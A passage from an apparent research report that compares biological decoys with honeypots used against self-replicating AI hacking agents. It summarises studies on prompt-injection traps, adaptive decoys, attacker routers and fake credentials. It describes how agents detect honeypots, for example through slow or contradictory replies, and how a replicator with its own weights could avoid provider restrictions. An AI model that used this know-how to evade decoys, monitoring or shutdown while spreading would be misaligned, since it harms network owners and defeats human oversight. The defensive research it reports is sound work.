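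But cattle also make it easier for a mosquito to find a meal. A mosquito that spends less time searching is less likely to die before it feeds, so more mosquitoes live long enough for the parasite to mature. They also take more blood meals, and each meal lets them lay more eggs.

A simplified version of the argument, with mostly invented numbers, shows how large this second effect can be. Suppose a mosquito needs an average of 20 hours to find a host when people are the only hosts. Adding an equal number of cattle that are as easy to find and as attractive as people cuts this to 10 hours. Suppose also that 80 per cent of mosquitoes survive the rest of each feeding cycle, and that the parasite takes three cycles to mature. The death rates in the table come from *Zooprophylaxis or zoopotentiation*.

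| Death rate while searching, per hour | Change in transmission between people after cattle arrive |
|---|---|
| 0 | −75% |
| 0.02 | −23% |
| 0.04 | +15% |
| 0.08 | +69% |

At a death rate of 0.04 per hour, cattle increase malaria transmission by 15 per cent even though they take half of all bites. They raise a mosquito's chance of surviving a search from 56 to 71 per cent and its chance of surviving three full cycles from 9 to 19 per cent. The average number of blood meals in a mosquito's life rises from 1 to 1.7. Together these changes produce 4.6 times as many pairs of bites far enough apart to pass on malaria. A quarter of those pairs connect two people, which gives 1.15 times as many person-to-person pairs as without cattle.

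The example keeps the number of newly hatched mosquitoes fixed. If the breeding pools have room for more young, the extra eggs will increase transmission further.

Saul concluded that zooprophylaxis may be ineffective at realistic mosquito death rates, but that using animals to lure mosquitoes to insecticide looked promising. He simulated the insecticide method with treated animals killing up to 60 per cent of the mosquitoes that fed on them. In the simplified example, when mosquitoes searching for a host have a death rate of 0.04, cattle that kill 40 per cent of the mosquitoes feeding on them cut transmission by 54 per cent, while untreated cattle raise it by 15 per cent.

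Field studies have produced equally mixed results. *Review of Issues on Residual Malaria Transmission* (2021) cites an analysis of 34 articles in which livestock had positive, negative or no effects on malaria control. Donnelly, Berrang-Ford and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic, realist review of zooprophylaxis for malaria control*, also argued that animals may draw mosquitoes towards people as well as away from them. Part of the variation comes from differences between kinds of mosquito. In a Tanzanian experiment reported in *Effect of non-human hosts on the human biting rate* (2023), researchers caught fewer *Anopheles arabiensis*, an important malaria carrier, but more *Culex* mosquitoes at a human-baited trap when calves surrounded it.

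Like untreated cattle, a decoy host could help the intruder it attracts. If it contained working passwords or gave an agent free access to a language model, a copy of the agent could use these resources against other machines.

### Trap crops and poisoned sugar

Farmers have a similar choice between feeding a pest and killing it when they grow a trap crop, a plant that lures insects away from the crop they intend to harvest. In *Biologists 'trick' viruses into extinction* (2007), Turner compares trap crops with his trap cells and says their main benefit is that farmers use less pesticide, because they need to spray only the plants the pests prefer.

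The spraying is essential if the insects can breed on the trap crop, because an untreated patch would produce more pests next to the main field. Diamondback moths, whose caterpillars eat cabbages, readily lay eggs on a weed called yellow rocket, but the caterpillars can't survive there. Agricultural researchers call such a plant a dead-end trap crop. It works without spraying because the insects can't multiply on it and spread to the main field. Similarly, a sealed decoy host could work without anybody removing the copies inside it, because they couldn't spread to other hosts.

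The largest trials of an attractive trap against malaria used bait stations containing sugar and an insecticide. Mosquitoes feed on sugar as well as blood, so the stations can kill them outdoors, where bed nets give no protection. Researchers ran the trials in Kenya, Mali and Zambia, which they chose for their different landscapes and patterns of malaria.

*Attractive targeted sugar baits for malaria control in western Kenya (ATSB-Kenya)* describes a trial in 70 groups of at least 100 households. Every group received bed nets, and a randomly chosen half also received bait stations. The researchers hung two stations outside each building and replaced them every six months for two years. The first round reached 33,180 of 33,419 buildings (99.3 per cent), and the whole trial used 268,268 stations. The main measure was the rate of malaria among children aged 1 to 14, and the analysis included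 2,869 children.

Despite this effort, the sugar-bait trials produced weak results against malaria. Bait on nearly every building can still miss many mosquitoes, because they also get sugar from plants. The benefit depends on how often mosquitoes choose the bait. Suppose the malaria parasite needs ten days to mature in a mosquito. If one mosquito in ten feeds on bait and dies each day, 65 per cent fewer will survive those ten days. If only one in a hundred does, the reduction is 10 per cent, even if every building has bait.

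The bait stations also have to stay in working order. Kyomuhangi, Yukich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating trends in damage to attractive targeted sugar baits (ATSBs)*, tracked damage to the stations during the second year of the Zambian trial. According to *Characteristics of the Western Province, Zambia, trial site*, the trial covered 122,023 people in sparsely populated villages spread over about 11,700 square kilometres, so stations on houses may miss mosquitoes that feed in the countryside between them.

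### Conditions that successful decoys share

In all these cases, success depends on how attractive the decoy is compared with its alternatives, so a defender can also improve a decoy by making real hosts harder to reach. The 2017 review *Zooprophylaxis as a control strategy for malaria* covers this approach, in which bed nets and indoor insecticide keep mosquitoes away from people while livestock in a separate shed attract them. Patching real machines on a computer network could similarly push agents towards decoys, if the decoys still appear easy to break into.

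Decoy coverage has to be high wherever the parasite searches. Turkington and colleagues also spread their phage outwards through a grid of small wells, with one run for each mixture of cultures. When a third of the wells held resistant bacteria, the density of phages ranged from a thousand to ten billion per millilitre across the grid. *Phage-Bacterial Dynamics with Spatial Structure* found a similar pattern in computer models in which debris that binds phages protected nearby bacteria. The phages persisted wherever there was no debris, and the density of bacteria rose less than a hundredfold, too little to explain how many survive in nature. Likewise, decoys in one part of a company's network do little to protect the other parts if a copy of the agent can spread there without encountering them.

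The decoy must also prevent nearly all reproduction. Berryhill, Manuel and colleagues (2023), in *The ecological consequences and evolution of retron-mediated suicide*, studied bacteria that kill themselves when a phage infects them, which destroys the phage too. In their model, this protected the population only if at least 98 per cent of infections ended that way. The threshold is this high because each successful infection releases 60 new phages, so one success in 60 infections replaces all the phages that entered. In experiments, bacteria with this defence eliminated or nearly eliminated the phage within 24 hours, which supported the general prediction. But the researchers couldn't test the exact threshold, because mutants that the phage couldn't attach to soon took over.

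The same model predicts that even a perfect suicide defence fails if enough ordinary bacteria are present to feed the phage. When the simulation began with one self-destroying bacterium for every hundred ordinary ones, the phage wiped out both kinds. Likewise, a few perfect decoys can't protect a network full of vulnerable machines.

The last condition, a loss to the visitor, is the hardest to apply to AI replicators. A phage that sticks to a trap cell is lost, as is a larva that attaches to the wrong snail. An AI copy that installs a successor in a decoy host loses only one attempt, because it stays on its own machine and can attack another target an hour later. To inflict a greater loss, the decoy has to raise an alarm that helps defenders find and shut down the original copy, much as insecticide on cattle kills mosquitoes that come to feed.

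## Honeypots and other decoys in computer networks

An attack on a working server may be hard to spot among thousands of ordinary requests. A honeypot has no ordinary users, so it can raise an alarm at the first contact with less risk of a false alarm (Provos, 2004, *A Virtual Honeypot Framework*).

A decoy can detect an intruder, delay it, divert it from real machines, and reveal its methods to the defender. These uses can conflict. The defender has to let the intruder continue in order to study its methods, but an AI copy that has touched a decoy can keep attacking other machines from its own host in the meantime.

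### Kinds of decoy and what they cost

A low-interaction honeypot imitates only parts of a computer, such as its replies to network requests. Provos's program Honeyd simulated thousands of these on one ordinary PC, each at an unused network address. He tested it with Nmap, a tool that guesses a machine's operating system from its replies. Nmap identified the simulated system in 555 of 600 cases and included it in a list of candidates in another 37. But an intruder cannot fully take over a simulated machine, so the defender sees only the first steps of an attack.

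A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real system that an intruder can take over. It reveals far more than a low-interaction honeypot, but it takes work to maintain, and the intruder may use it to attack other machines.

A honeytoken is a fake credential, key or file whose use reveals the intruder. It takes almost no effort to make and can sit on a real machine, where a copy of the agent searching for passwords would come across it. The honeytoken works only if the copy tries to use it.

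A tarpit answers slowly to waste the visitor's time. Suppose a scanner handles one address at a time and normally spends a second on each. If a tenth of the addresses are tarpits that hold it for five minutes, its average rises to about 31 seconds per address. A scanner that gives up after a few seconds, or works on many addresses at once, loses much less time.

In 2005, Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues proposed a decoy that protects a server in real use, in *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*. Detectors inspect all incoming traffic and send anything unusual to a "shadow", a version of the same program that has extra checks and shares the real program's data. If the shadow detects an attack, it undoes any changes and the system blocks similar requests. If the request is harmless, the user gets a normal answer slightly late. The detectors can therefore be very sensitive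 without turning away legitimate users. The extra checks slowed a web server by about 20 per cent. They caught only attacks that corrupt a program's memory, so they would miss a copy of an AI agent that logged in with a stolen password.

| Decoy | Jobs it does | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low-interaction honeypot | Detects; gathers basic knowledge; delays and diverts briefly | Cheap, but easier to recognise |
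| High-interaction honeypot | All four, and gathers the most knowledge | Upkeep, and the risk that an intruder attacks from it |
| Honeytoken | Detects; can divert an intruder to a honeypot | Very cheap, but silent until somebody uses it |
| Tarpit | Delays | Cheap, but weak against impatient or parallel scanners |
| Shadow copy | Detects; diverts suspect requests; gathers knowledge | Slower replies and changes to the protected software |

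### A simulated worm among honeypots

Provos also simulated how honeypots would affect a worm like Code Red, which spread across the internet in 2001. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses. The worm started on 150 machines, and each infected machine tried 50 random addresses a second. The defender switched on up to 262,000 honeypots, either 20 minutes or an hour after the start. The defender cleaned and immunised any infected machine within a second of its contacting a honeypot.

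If the defender waited an hour, the worm infected every vulnerable machine however many honeypots there were, but with a wait of 20 minutes, 262,000 honeypots kept some machines from being infected.

This result is weaker than it may sound, as we can see by working through the standard epidemic model Provos used, with his figures. An infected machine at first finds a new victim about every four minutes, so the worm has infected about 21,600 machines after 20 minutes and nearly all the vulnerable ones after an hour. If 262,000 honeypots start working at 20 minutes, about 57 per cent of the vulnerable machines still catch the worm eventually, and with 65,000 honeypots more than 99 per cent do.

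The defender needs so many honeypots to keep down the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other machines that each infected machine infects. A random probe is as likely to hit any one honeypot as any one vulnerable machine, and an infected machine stops spreading the worm after its first contact with a honeypot, because the defender then cleans it. Early in the outbreak, R is therefore the number of vulnerable machines divided by the number of honeypots. For 360,000 vulnerable machines, R is about 1.4 with 262,000 honeypots, 5.5 with 65,000, and 90 with 4,000. To bring R below 1 from the start, the defender would need more honeypots than there are vulnerable machines. A worm that scans faster leaves less time to respond but doesn't change R.

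Without the clean-up, even 262,000 honeypots would not have slowed the worm. They occupied unused addresses, so the probes they absorbed would otherwise have reached no machine.

The assumption that a machine can be cleaned within a second is also the boldest. Most infected machines would belong to strangers, so the defender would need a way into them, as well as a repair prepared before the outbreak. Provos thought that immunising machines known to be infected might be appropriate, but that patching vulnerable machines across the internet without permission was probably unfeasible for ethical reasons. The assumption is more plausible inside a company, where the defender can disconnect a machine without asking anyone.

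### Why a choosing agent meets different decoys

The capture share, written q, is the fraction of a copy's attempts that go to decoys. For a random scanner, it is the decoys' share of the addresses it tries. Even Provos's 262,000 honeypots took up only one address in 16,000. With ten honeypots, a single infected machine in his simulation would have hit one about every 99 days. In *Honey@home*, Antonatos, Markatos and Anagnostakis call this a pressing problem, because timely detection requires honeypots across a large part of the address space and many organisations can't afford that.

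For a copy that chooses its targets, the capture share depends on how attractive the decoys are. Suppose a network has H real hosts and D decoys, a copy can see all of them, and each decoy is w times as attractive as a real host. If the copy picks targets in proportion to their attractiveness, then

q = wD / (wD + H).

In a network of 90 real hosts and 10 decoys, a copy of the agent that is equally likely to target any machine sends 10 per cent of its attempts to decoys. If it is nine times as likely to target a given decoy as a given real host, the share rises to 50 per cent. If it has learned to distrust machines that look like the decoys, and is only a tenth as likely to target one, the share falls to about 1 per cent.

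A decoy also has to be among the machines the copy considers. Anagnostakis and colleagues warned that ordinary honeypots detect scanning worms well but miss attackers who go straight to a known target. They also miss worms that carry a prepared list of addresses or find their next targets through information on the machines they infect. An AI agent can find targets from such information by reading the saved connections and configuration files on its host. A defender can plant a honeytoken in those files, consisting of a honeypot's address and a fake password, to lead the agent to the honeypot.

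### Picking AI agents out of ordinary attacks

Some researchers have built honeypots to find out whether any attackers are AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe one from Palisade Research, the group that later ran the replication experiments. They modified Cowrie, an open-source honeypot that imitates a server that accepts remote logins, and hid messages to language models in its welcome text, its files and its replies to common commands. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

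One hidden message contained an instruction to enter a meaningless command before continuing. An ordinary attack script would ignore this, but a language model might obey. Visitors that obeyed were then sent a request to reveal their original instructions. Since a person could also follow the messages, the researchers measured response times too. Their own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. Timing alone would not have been enough, because most ordinary attack scripts answer as quickly as the agents.

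The researchers used ten network addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave the servers sensitive-sounding names, such as one suggesting a defence ministry, and listed them in search engines for internet-connected machines. In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, of which 8 came from potential AI agents, or about one in a million.

Even these eight are uncertain. One visitor obeyed the hidden message and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but never revealed its instructions. Another also obeyed but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. The count may also be too low, because the method misses any agent that ignores the hidden messages.

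Agents have become much more capable since those three months, so the figure of one in a million can't be used to estimate attacks in late 2026. The timing test may also be less reliable now, because a model that reasons at length before each command can be as slow as a person.

### Fake model servers

A more recent honeypot imitates an Ollama server, which an AI replicator might find useful. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, and by default it doesn't require a password. A search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone can reach. A copy of the replicator that can't run a model on its own host could send its prompts to one of them.

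*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a honeypot that answers like an Ollama server but has no language model behind it. The simpler of its two versions gives fixed replies. The other keeps a record of each visitor while the visitor is active, updates its list of installed models when the visitor changes it, and uses rules to answer sums and requests to repeat a phrase. Because both could reply faster than a real server, the researchers timed Ollama and added matching delays. A visitor who switches to another model waits about 53 seconds, as if the server were loading it into memory.

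Each version of the honeypot ran on a commercial cloud and on a university network for 84 days, from June to September 2026. The four honeypots recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Nearly four fifths of these interactions were only queries about which software or models the server had.

Many visitors then checked whether a model was answering. About 60 per cent of the requests to the main text-generation service were sums, such as 7 times 8, and others asked the service to reverse a random string of letters. Elzer and colleagues think these questions were probably tests of access or of the model's abilities. A honeypot without a model can pass such tests only if its designers anticipated them.

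Visitors from only 45 addresses sent 3,832 requests to download models, at least 501 of them for models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Others tried to read cloud passwords and login keys, install software that mines cryptocurrency, or make the model use tools, such as those for reading and writing files. Someone changed the model's instructions so that it would ask users for a bitcoin donation.

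The number of requests is a poor measure of how convincing a honeypot is. The simpler of two versions received 203,303 requests and the other received 87,584, although about the same number of addresses contacted each. A few persistent visitors accounted for much of the difference, and one sent 63,690 requests to a single honeypot.

Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the honeypots to attack third parties or try to move to other machines, but Ollure's closed design gave visitors little opportunity to do either. They also sorted the traffic by what visitors did, not by whether an AI agent was in control. OllamaDrama therefore shows that open model servers attract intruders, but not how many of them were AI agents or whether any were trying to replicate.

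### Honeypots that use a language model

A honeypot with a language model can answer questions that its designers didn't foresee. The model generates the replies of a computer that doesn't exist, so an intruder can interact with it at length without gaining a real machine to misuse. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a review of such honeypots, that the aim is to combine the realism of a high-interaction honeypot with the safety of a simple one.

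Results on the open internet have been modest. In one three-week deployment that the review covers, attackers who did more than scan entered an average of 2.96 commands on an ordinary Cowrie honeypot and 5.83 on the best version with a language model. But 99.2 per cent of all activity came from simple scanning scripts, which do too little to test a realistic decoy.

Bridges and colleagues argue that these honeypots are best aimed at AI agents. Scripts are too simple to justify the cost of a language model, while skilled people will notice what a simulation can't do. For example, the simulation can report a successful download when no data has crossed the network. A self-replicating agent could likewise notice that its new copy never starts.

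*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested honeypots that imitated 16 web applications, using five inexpensive language models to write the replies. AI hacking agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, attacked them. Each agent had a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password, and could leave if it suspected a honeypot.

The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to a honeypot with a language model, compared with 30.7 to one that followed fixed rules. They identified most of the rule-based honeypots but only 24 per cent of those with a language model. Running an agent cost on average 3.5 times as much as running the honeypot it attacked. Gemini CLI detected more honeypots than the other agents, but it mistook real applications for honeypots at a similarly high rate.

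The researchers also gave the honeypots extra instructions, with mixed results:

| Extra instruction to the honeypot | Requests per visit | Honeypots detected | Tests of normal function passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Convince the attacker that the application is secure | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |
| Try prompt injection on AI attackers | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |

Honeypots with the first extra instruction kept agents busy for longer, but the agents recognised them more often. Prompt injection usually failed and revealed the honeypot. Some honeypots used it on harmless test requests, so they passed fewer tests of normal function.

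An agent can spend a long time on a decoy without being convinced that it is real. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 Nano gave the least accurate imitations, yet agents sent it the most requests. Its odd replies may have given them more to investigate. This is useful for delaying an agent, but an agent that remembers the odd replies may recognise the next decoy sooner.

Slow replies are another weakness. The median wait ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, depending on the model, and agents repeatedly cited delays as evidence of a honeypot. In another test, against Gemini CLI, a faster model that reused stored replies cut the wait to 0.2 seconds. But Gemini CLI detected that honeypot 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the same model wrote a new reply each time. Agents in the main tests often noticed replies that contradicted earlier ones, and reusing old replies probably makes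 contradictions more common.

Vero and colleagues told every agent which application to attack, so their results show how long a decoy can keep an agent occupied once the agent has reached it, but not whether an agent would choose the decoy over a real machine.

### What would attract a replicator

A decoy should appear to offer the hardware, the way in and the time that a copy of the agent needs. If the copy relies on a model running on another machine, an open model server like the one Ollure imitates may be a more attractive target than a machine with powerful GPUs.

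Ollama servers are a good disguise for a decoy because real owners often leave them open, which makes a missing password less suspicious. A decoy can also look neglected, with outdated software and no visible security tools, to suggest that a copy of the agent would have plenty of time before anyone noticed it. Meanwhile, the defender records everything from outside the machine.

A copy that chooses targets sensibly would multiply its chance of entering a machine by its chance of running the model there, since a powerful machine is worthless if the copy can't get in. If a server appears to offer a 2 per cent chance of entry and a 90 per cent chance of running the model, the chance of a working copy is 1.8 per cent. A workstation with chances of 20 and 30 per cent offers 6 per cent, so it is the better target despite its weaker hardware. A defender using the server as a decoy would gain little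 by advertising more GPUs, because even a certainty of running the model would raise the apparent chance of success only to 2 per cent. Making the server look as easy to enter as the workstation would raise that chance to 18 per cent.

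## Experiments with decoys against AI agents

An AI agent can spend hours on a decoy and still successfully attack the real machine. At least seven studies since 2024 have let AI agents attack systems with and without decoys and counted how often the agents succeeded against the real target. The results range from complete protection to almost none.

### First results, 2024 and 2025

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a program that adds a decoy service to a real server. The decoy is either a file server that lets anyone log in or a login page with an obvious database flaw. Once an agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis hides a prompt injection in the reply. The injection either sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders or tricks it into running a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Mantis waits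 for the break-in because a visitor who exploits a flaw is probably hostile and agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

Three open-source hacking agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three practice machines with flaws that were very easy to exploit. They succeeded in 134 of 150 runs without the Mantis defence and in 11 of 450 with it. Using easy machines made the test fairer. On two harder machines, the best agent failed all ten attempts even without Mantis, so failures there would not have been evidence that the defence worked.

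When Mantis failed to trap an agent, it was usually because the agent had bungled its attack on the decoy login page and moved on to the next most promising service, which could be the real one. This kind of decoy therefore has to be easier to break into than the machine it protects.

Pasquini and colleagues didn't test the decoys without the prompt injections, so their results can't show how much each contributed. The injections usually failed in 2026 tests by Vero and colleagues, so they have probably also become less effective since 2024. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes a newer variant from the security company Tracebit, whose researchers hid instructions next to passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud. The instructions are to do something the model's developer has forbidden, such as explain how to produce anthrax spores, and the model often abandons the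 attack. Schneier points out that this works only on models with such restrictions. A replicator that carries its own weights could use a model without those restrictions.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) relied mainly on misinformation. Their tool, CHeaT, puts false text where an agent is likely to read it, such as in file names, logs and the greetings that network services send. Some of this text describes a machine as having no known flaws, and some lists dozens of invented flaws and passwords for the agent to pursue.

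Clutter works against some agents because they keep a written list of possible tasks and choose from it at each step. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT, a hacking agent, a list containing one obviously valuable task and then added useless ones. With about 60 useless tasks, the agent chose correctly only about a fifth of the time.

In the full test, PentestGPT ran on GPT-4o and attacked 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted texts on each machine and three times without. It never broke into a machine that had the texts. The researchers therefore report 100 per cent protection, but the agent also failed to break into four of the 11 machines when the texts were absent.

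*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested decoys on emulated company networks. An attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of 10 with each of three decoy strategies. These are too few trials to show that decoys reduced theft. If a strategy had no effect and two successes fell at random among 20 trials, both would fall in the ten without decoys about 24 per cent of the time. The share of commands the agent spent on decoys, between 88 and 92 per cent, is more informative.

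Singer and colleagues also tested attack programs that follow a fixed plan. Decoys alone delayed these programs but rarely stopped them, because the programs had time to try every route. Defenders did much better when they restored any machine that touched a decoy.

Monitoring made the decoys much more effective. In a network modelled on the one hackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017, one attack program achieved all its goals without decoys and 86 per cent of them against 10 honeypots and 50 fake credentials. It achieved only 3 per cent when the defenders also recorded low-level activity on every host, which revealed contact with the decoys more reliably. The benefit was smaller in a network modelled on Colonial Pipeline's, where the figure fell from 100 to 60 per cent.

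Decoys also had little effect on an attacker that already knew the network. On the Equifax network, one set of decoys slowed an exploring attacker by 49 per cent, but an attacker with prior knowledge by only about 2.5 per cent.

### Decoys that grow during the attack

Fixed decoys have worked less well against newer agents. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed decoys, including false files and prompt injections like those in Mantis and CHeaT, against six language models. On average, a decoy influenced an agent's behaviour in less than a fifth of its first 20 steps.

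The agents' logs show the likely reasons. Six of the 13 decoys had nothing to do with whatever the agent was investigating, so it ignored them. It looked into another five, such as fake accounts and writable files, but gave up after one or two unsuccessful checks. The last two were text-encoding tricks, which the agent recognized while it continued with an attack that was already working.

AgentSnare, the system that Wang and colleagues built in response, creates its decoys while the agent explores. A program in front of the real web application advertises a maintenance login where hackers routinely look, such as in comments in the page's code. The login leads to a simulated computer. When the agent opens a file that has no contents yet, a small language model generates some to suit what the agent seems to be looking for. Ordinary software then checks the contents against a record of everything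 the agent has already seen, and saves them. The file therefore stays consistent when the agent reopens it, and any changes the agent makes persist.

The researchers trained the small model on 24,807 examples from simulated attacks. At each step of an attack, a larger model proposed several fakes, and a simulated attacker reacted to each. The researchers kept the fake that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy.

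In the main experiment, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each attacked 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of applications with real, publicly documented flaws. An agent had three runs of up to 200 tool calls (commands or requests) against each application, and the researchers counted an exploit if at least one run succeeded. They compared AgentSnare with fixed decoys, with Cowrie and with HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses a language model to write its replies.

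| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence | Attacker–target pairs with a real exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The figure of 0 out of 60 overstates the evidence, because 31 of the pairs produced no exploit even without a defence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 that did. The fall from 29 to 0 is still a large effect, and an agent that expected decoys also failed to exploit any of the 15 applications.

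The lost tool calls alone probably don't explain this. Claude Opus 4.6 spent 34 per cent of its calls on HoneyLLMd and still exploited 7 of the 15 applications, but with AgentSnare it spent 47 per cent and exploited none. Nine in ten of the agents' claims of success were based on decoy evidence, so they may have neglected the real flaw because they thought they had already found a way in.

AgentSnare leaves the real flaw open, so this protection lasts only while the agent pursues the decoy instead. The agents still sent some requests to the real application, and every run ended within 200 calls. An agent allowed more calls might eventually return to the real flaw and exploit it.

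Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSnare with parts removed, using a different attacker. This attacker exploited 6 of the 15 applications when there was no defence, and 3 when the small model had no special training. When a stronger general-purpose model wrote the replies, the attacker exploited 4 applications without the software that keeps the decoy consistent and 1 with it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that better-written replies can't make up for inconsistencies in the decoy.

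AgentSnare also avoids the slow replies that gave away the honeypots tested by Vero and colleagues. Its typical response time was about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once, because the small model runs locally and the software answers repeated questions without calling the model.

### Decoys next to an easy target

AgentTrap also adapts its replies to the agent, but it protected its target far less well. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) set up a web application with a real database flaw at one address and a honeypot at another. A language model controls the honeypot's replies and makes the honeypot look more vulnerable as the agent shows more interest. The honeypot eventually requests an API key, the credential the agent uses to access its own language model, as though the attack required one.

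The researchers tested eight publicly available hacking agents, each with two language models, and ran every combination three times. The agents stole the protected data in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 per cent) without a defence and in 38 of 48 (79.2 per cent) with AgentTrap. They succeeded in 44 runs with a honeypot that gave one fixed reply and in 43 with one that always asked for the key after three interactions.

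Six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, and five of those six used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The three agents that ran on Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without a defence and in 16 of 18 with AgentTrap. With only three runs per combination, a difference of one success could easily be due to chance.

CAI and PentestAgent were also the only agents that revealed their API keys, which they did in nine runs. In at least two of these runs, they also stole the real data. Several agents running on Claude models recognised the request for their key as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Strix couldn't have complied, because it keeps its key where its hacking tools can't reach it.

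If a replicator's copies all use one account with a model provider, a captured key could let the provider close that account and stop every copy. It would not stop copies that run their own weights.

### Moving the attacker to an isolated copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real flaw exploitable throughout the attack. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) instead tested a defence that cuts off an attacker's access to the real application as soon as the attacker reveals itself.

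Before the attack, two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 study the application's source code. One lists up to ten places that an attacker is likely to try, and the other designs fake pages and credentials. During the attack, a program called the router checks every visitor's requests and decides where to send them. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the listed places, the router treats the visitor as a confirmed attacker and sends all its later requests to a copy of the application. This copy has its own network and storage and contains a fake secret.

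This router permanently moves the attacker to a copy that contains nothing valuable, unlike the shadow honeypot of 2005, which evaluated each request separately.

Roh and colleagues used two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-source hacking framework ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026. Each attacker attempted every task once without a defence and once with the decoys and router.

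| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with defence | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | Not reported for each run |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

In most of the invalid runs, ARTEX used a forbidden web tool, and it didn't compromise the real target in any of them. The researchers designed the defence after watching Claude Opus 4.8 attack the original 40 tasks, so the 20 new tasks provide the cleanest evidence.

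The last column shows that the defence often redirected ARTEX's attacks without stopping them. On 26 of the 60 tasks, ARTEX successfully exploited the isolated copy while the real application remained safe. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to using a decoy host, because the intruder takes over a working system and can't reach anything else from it if the isolation holds.

The router has to identify the attacker before an exploit reaches the real application. It typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. The planning agents had predicted the location of the real flaw in only 22 of 39 plans for the first 40 tasks. In six cases where they missed a flaw that ARTEX could exploit without the defence, ARTEX still revealed itself by first touching a decoy or attacking another predicted place. The router might have missed an attacker that went straight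 to the flaw.

A single contact with a decoy is enough to move an attacker, so this defence can work even if the agent later recognises the decoy as fake. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs, half of them with an extended version of the defence, but the defence protected most of the targets from Claude too.

Roh and colleagues ran each task only once per condition and acknowledge that they didn't compare their defence with simply blocking confirmed attackers. Blocking would also have kept them out of the real application. The copy may have an advantage over blocking, because an attacker that doesn't notice anything is wrong has no reason to try again from another address, but the experiment didn't test this.

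The router could also recognise a returning attacker unusually easily, because each attacker used its own dedicated connection. On the open internet, an attacker that changed its address would look like a new visitor. This is a particular problem with a replicator, because each copy on another machine starts with a new address. The router would have to identify every copy separately, unless defenders shared what they had learned from the first.

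### What hardening achieves without decoys

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared a system that had decoys with an undefended one. This comparison doesn't show whether the defender would have done better to spend the same effort on closing the weakness.

He began with a small trial on a mock records service, where a debugging page leaked a real access key. The decoys, which included a backup file with a fake key, were elsewhere on the service. An agent based on a model with 9.7 billion parameters found the real key and downloaded the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. It did the same when some of the decoys adapted to its behaviour. He ran each setup only once, and in the third, which had no decoys, the agent found the key but ran out of time before using it. The trial therefore shows only that an agent can ignore decoys when a real weakness is easy to find.

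For the main study, Ghifiardi moved the decoy to where the agent had found the leak. He used a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Records stolen | Attacker locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a decoy | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

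Closing the leak was enough to prevent every theft, so the decoy added no measurable prevention. But in 19 of the 20 sessions with the decoy, the agent used the fake key, and the service identified the agent and refused its requests for 15 minutes. In the other session, the agent read the page with the fake key but sent a different credential, which the service rejected without locking the agent out.

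The lockout can be fast and precise. In a separate test on Google's cloud, a client logged in to a honeypot, and the records service refused its next request about 0.3 seconds after the login began, although the client held a valid key. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In another test, several agents attacked the service together. Three of the five attackers used the fake key and lost access within a minute of receiving it, while the others kept theirs. (A legitimate agent also took the bait in one run.)

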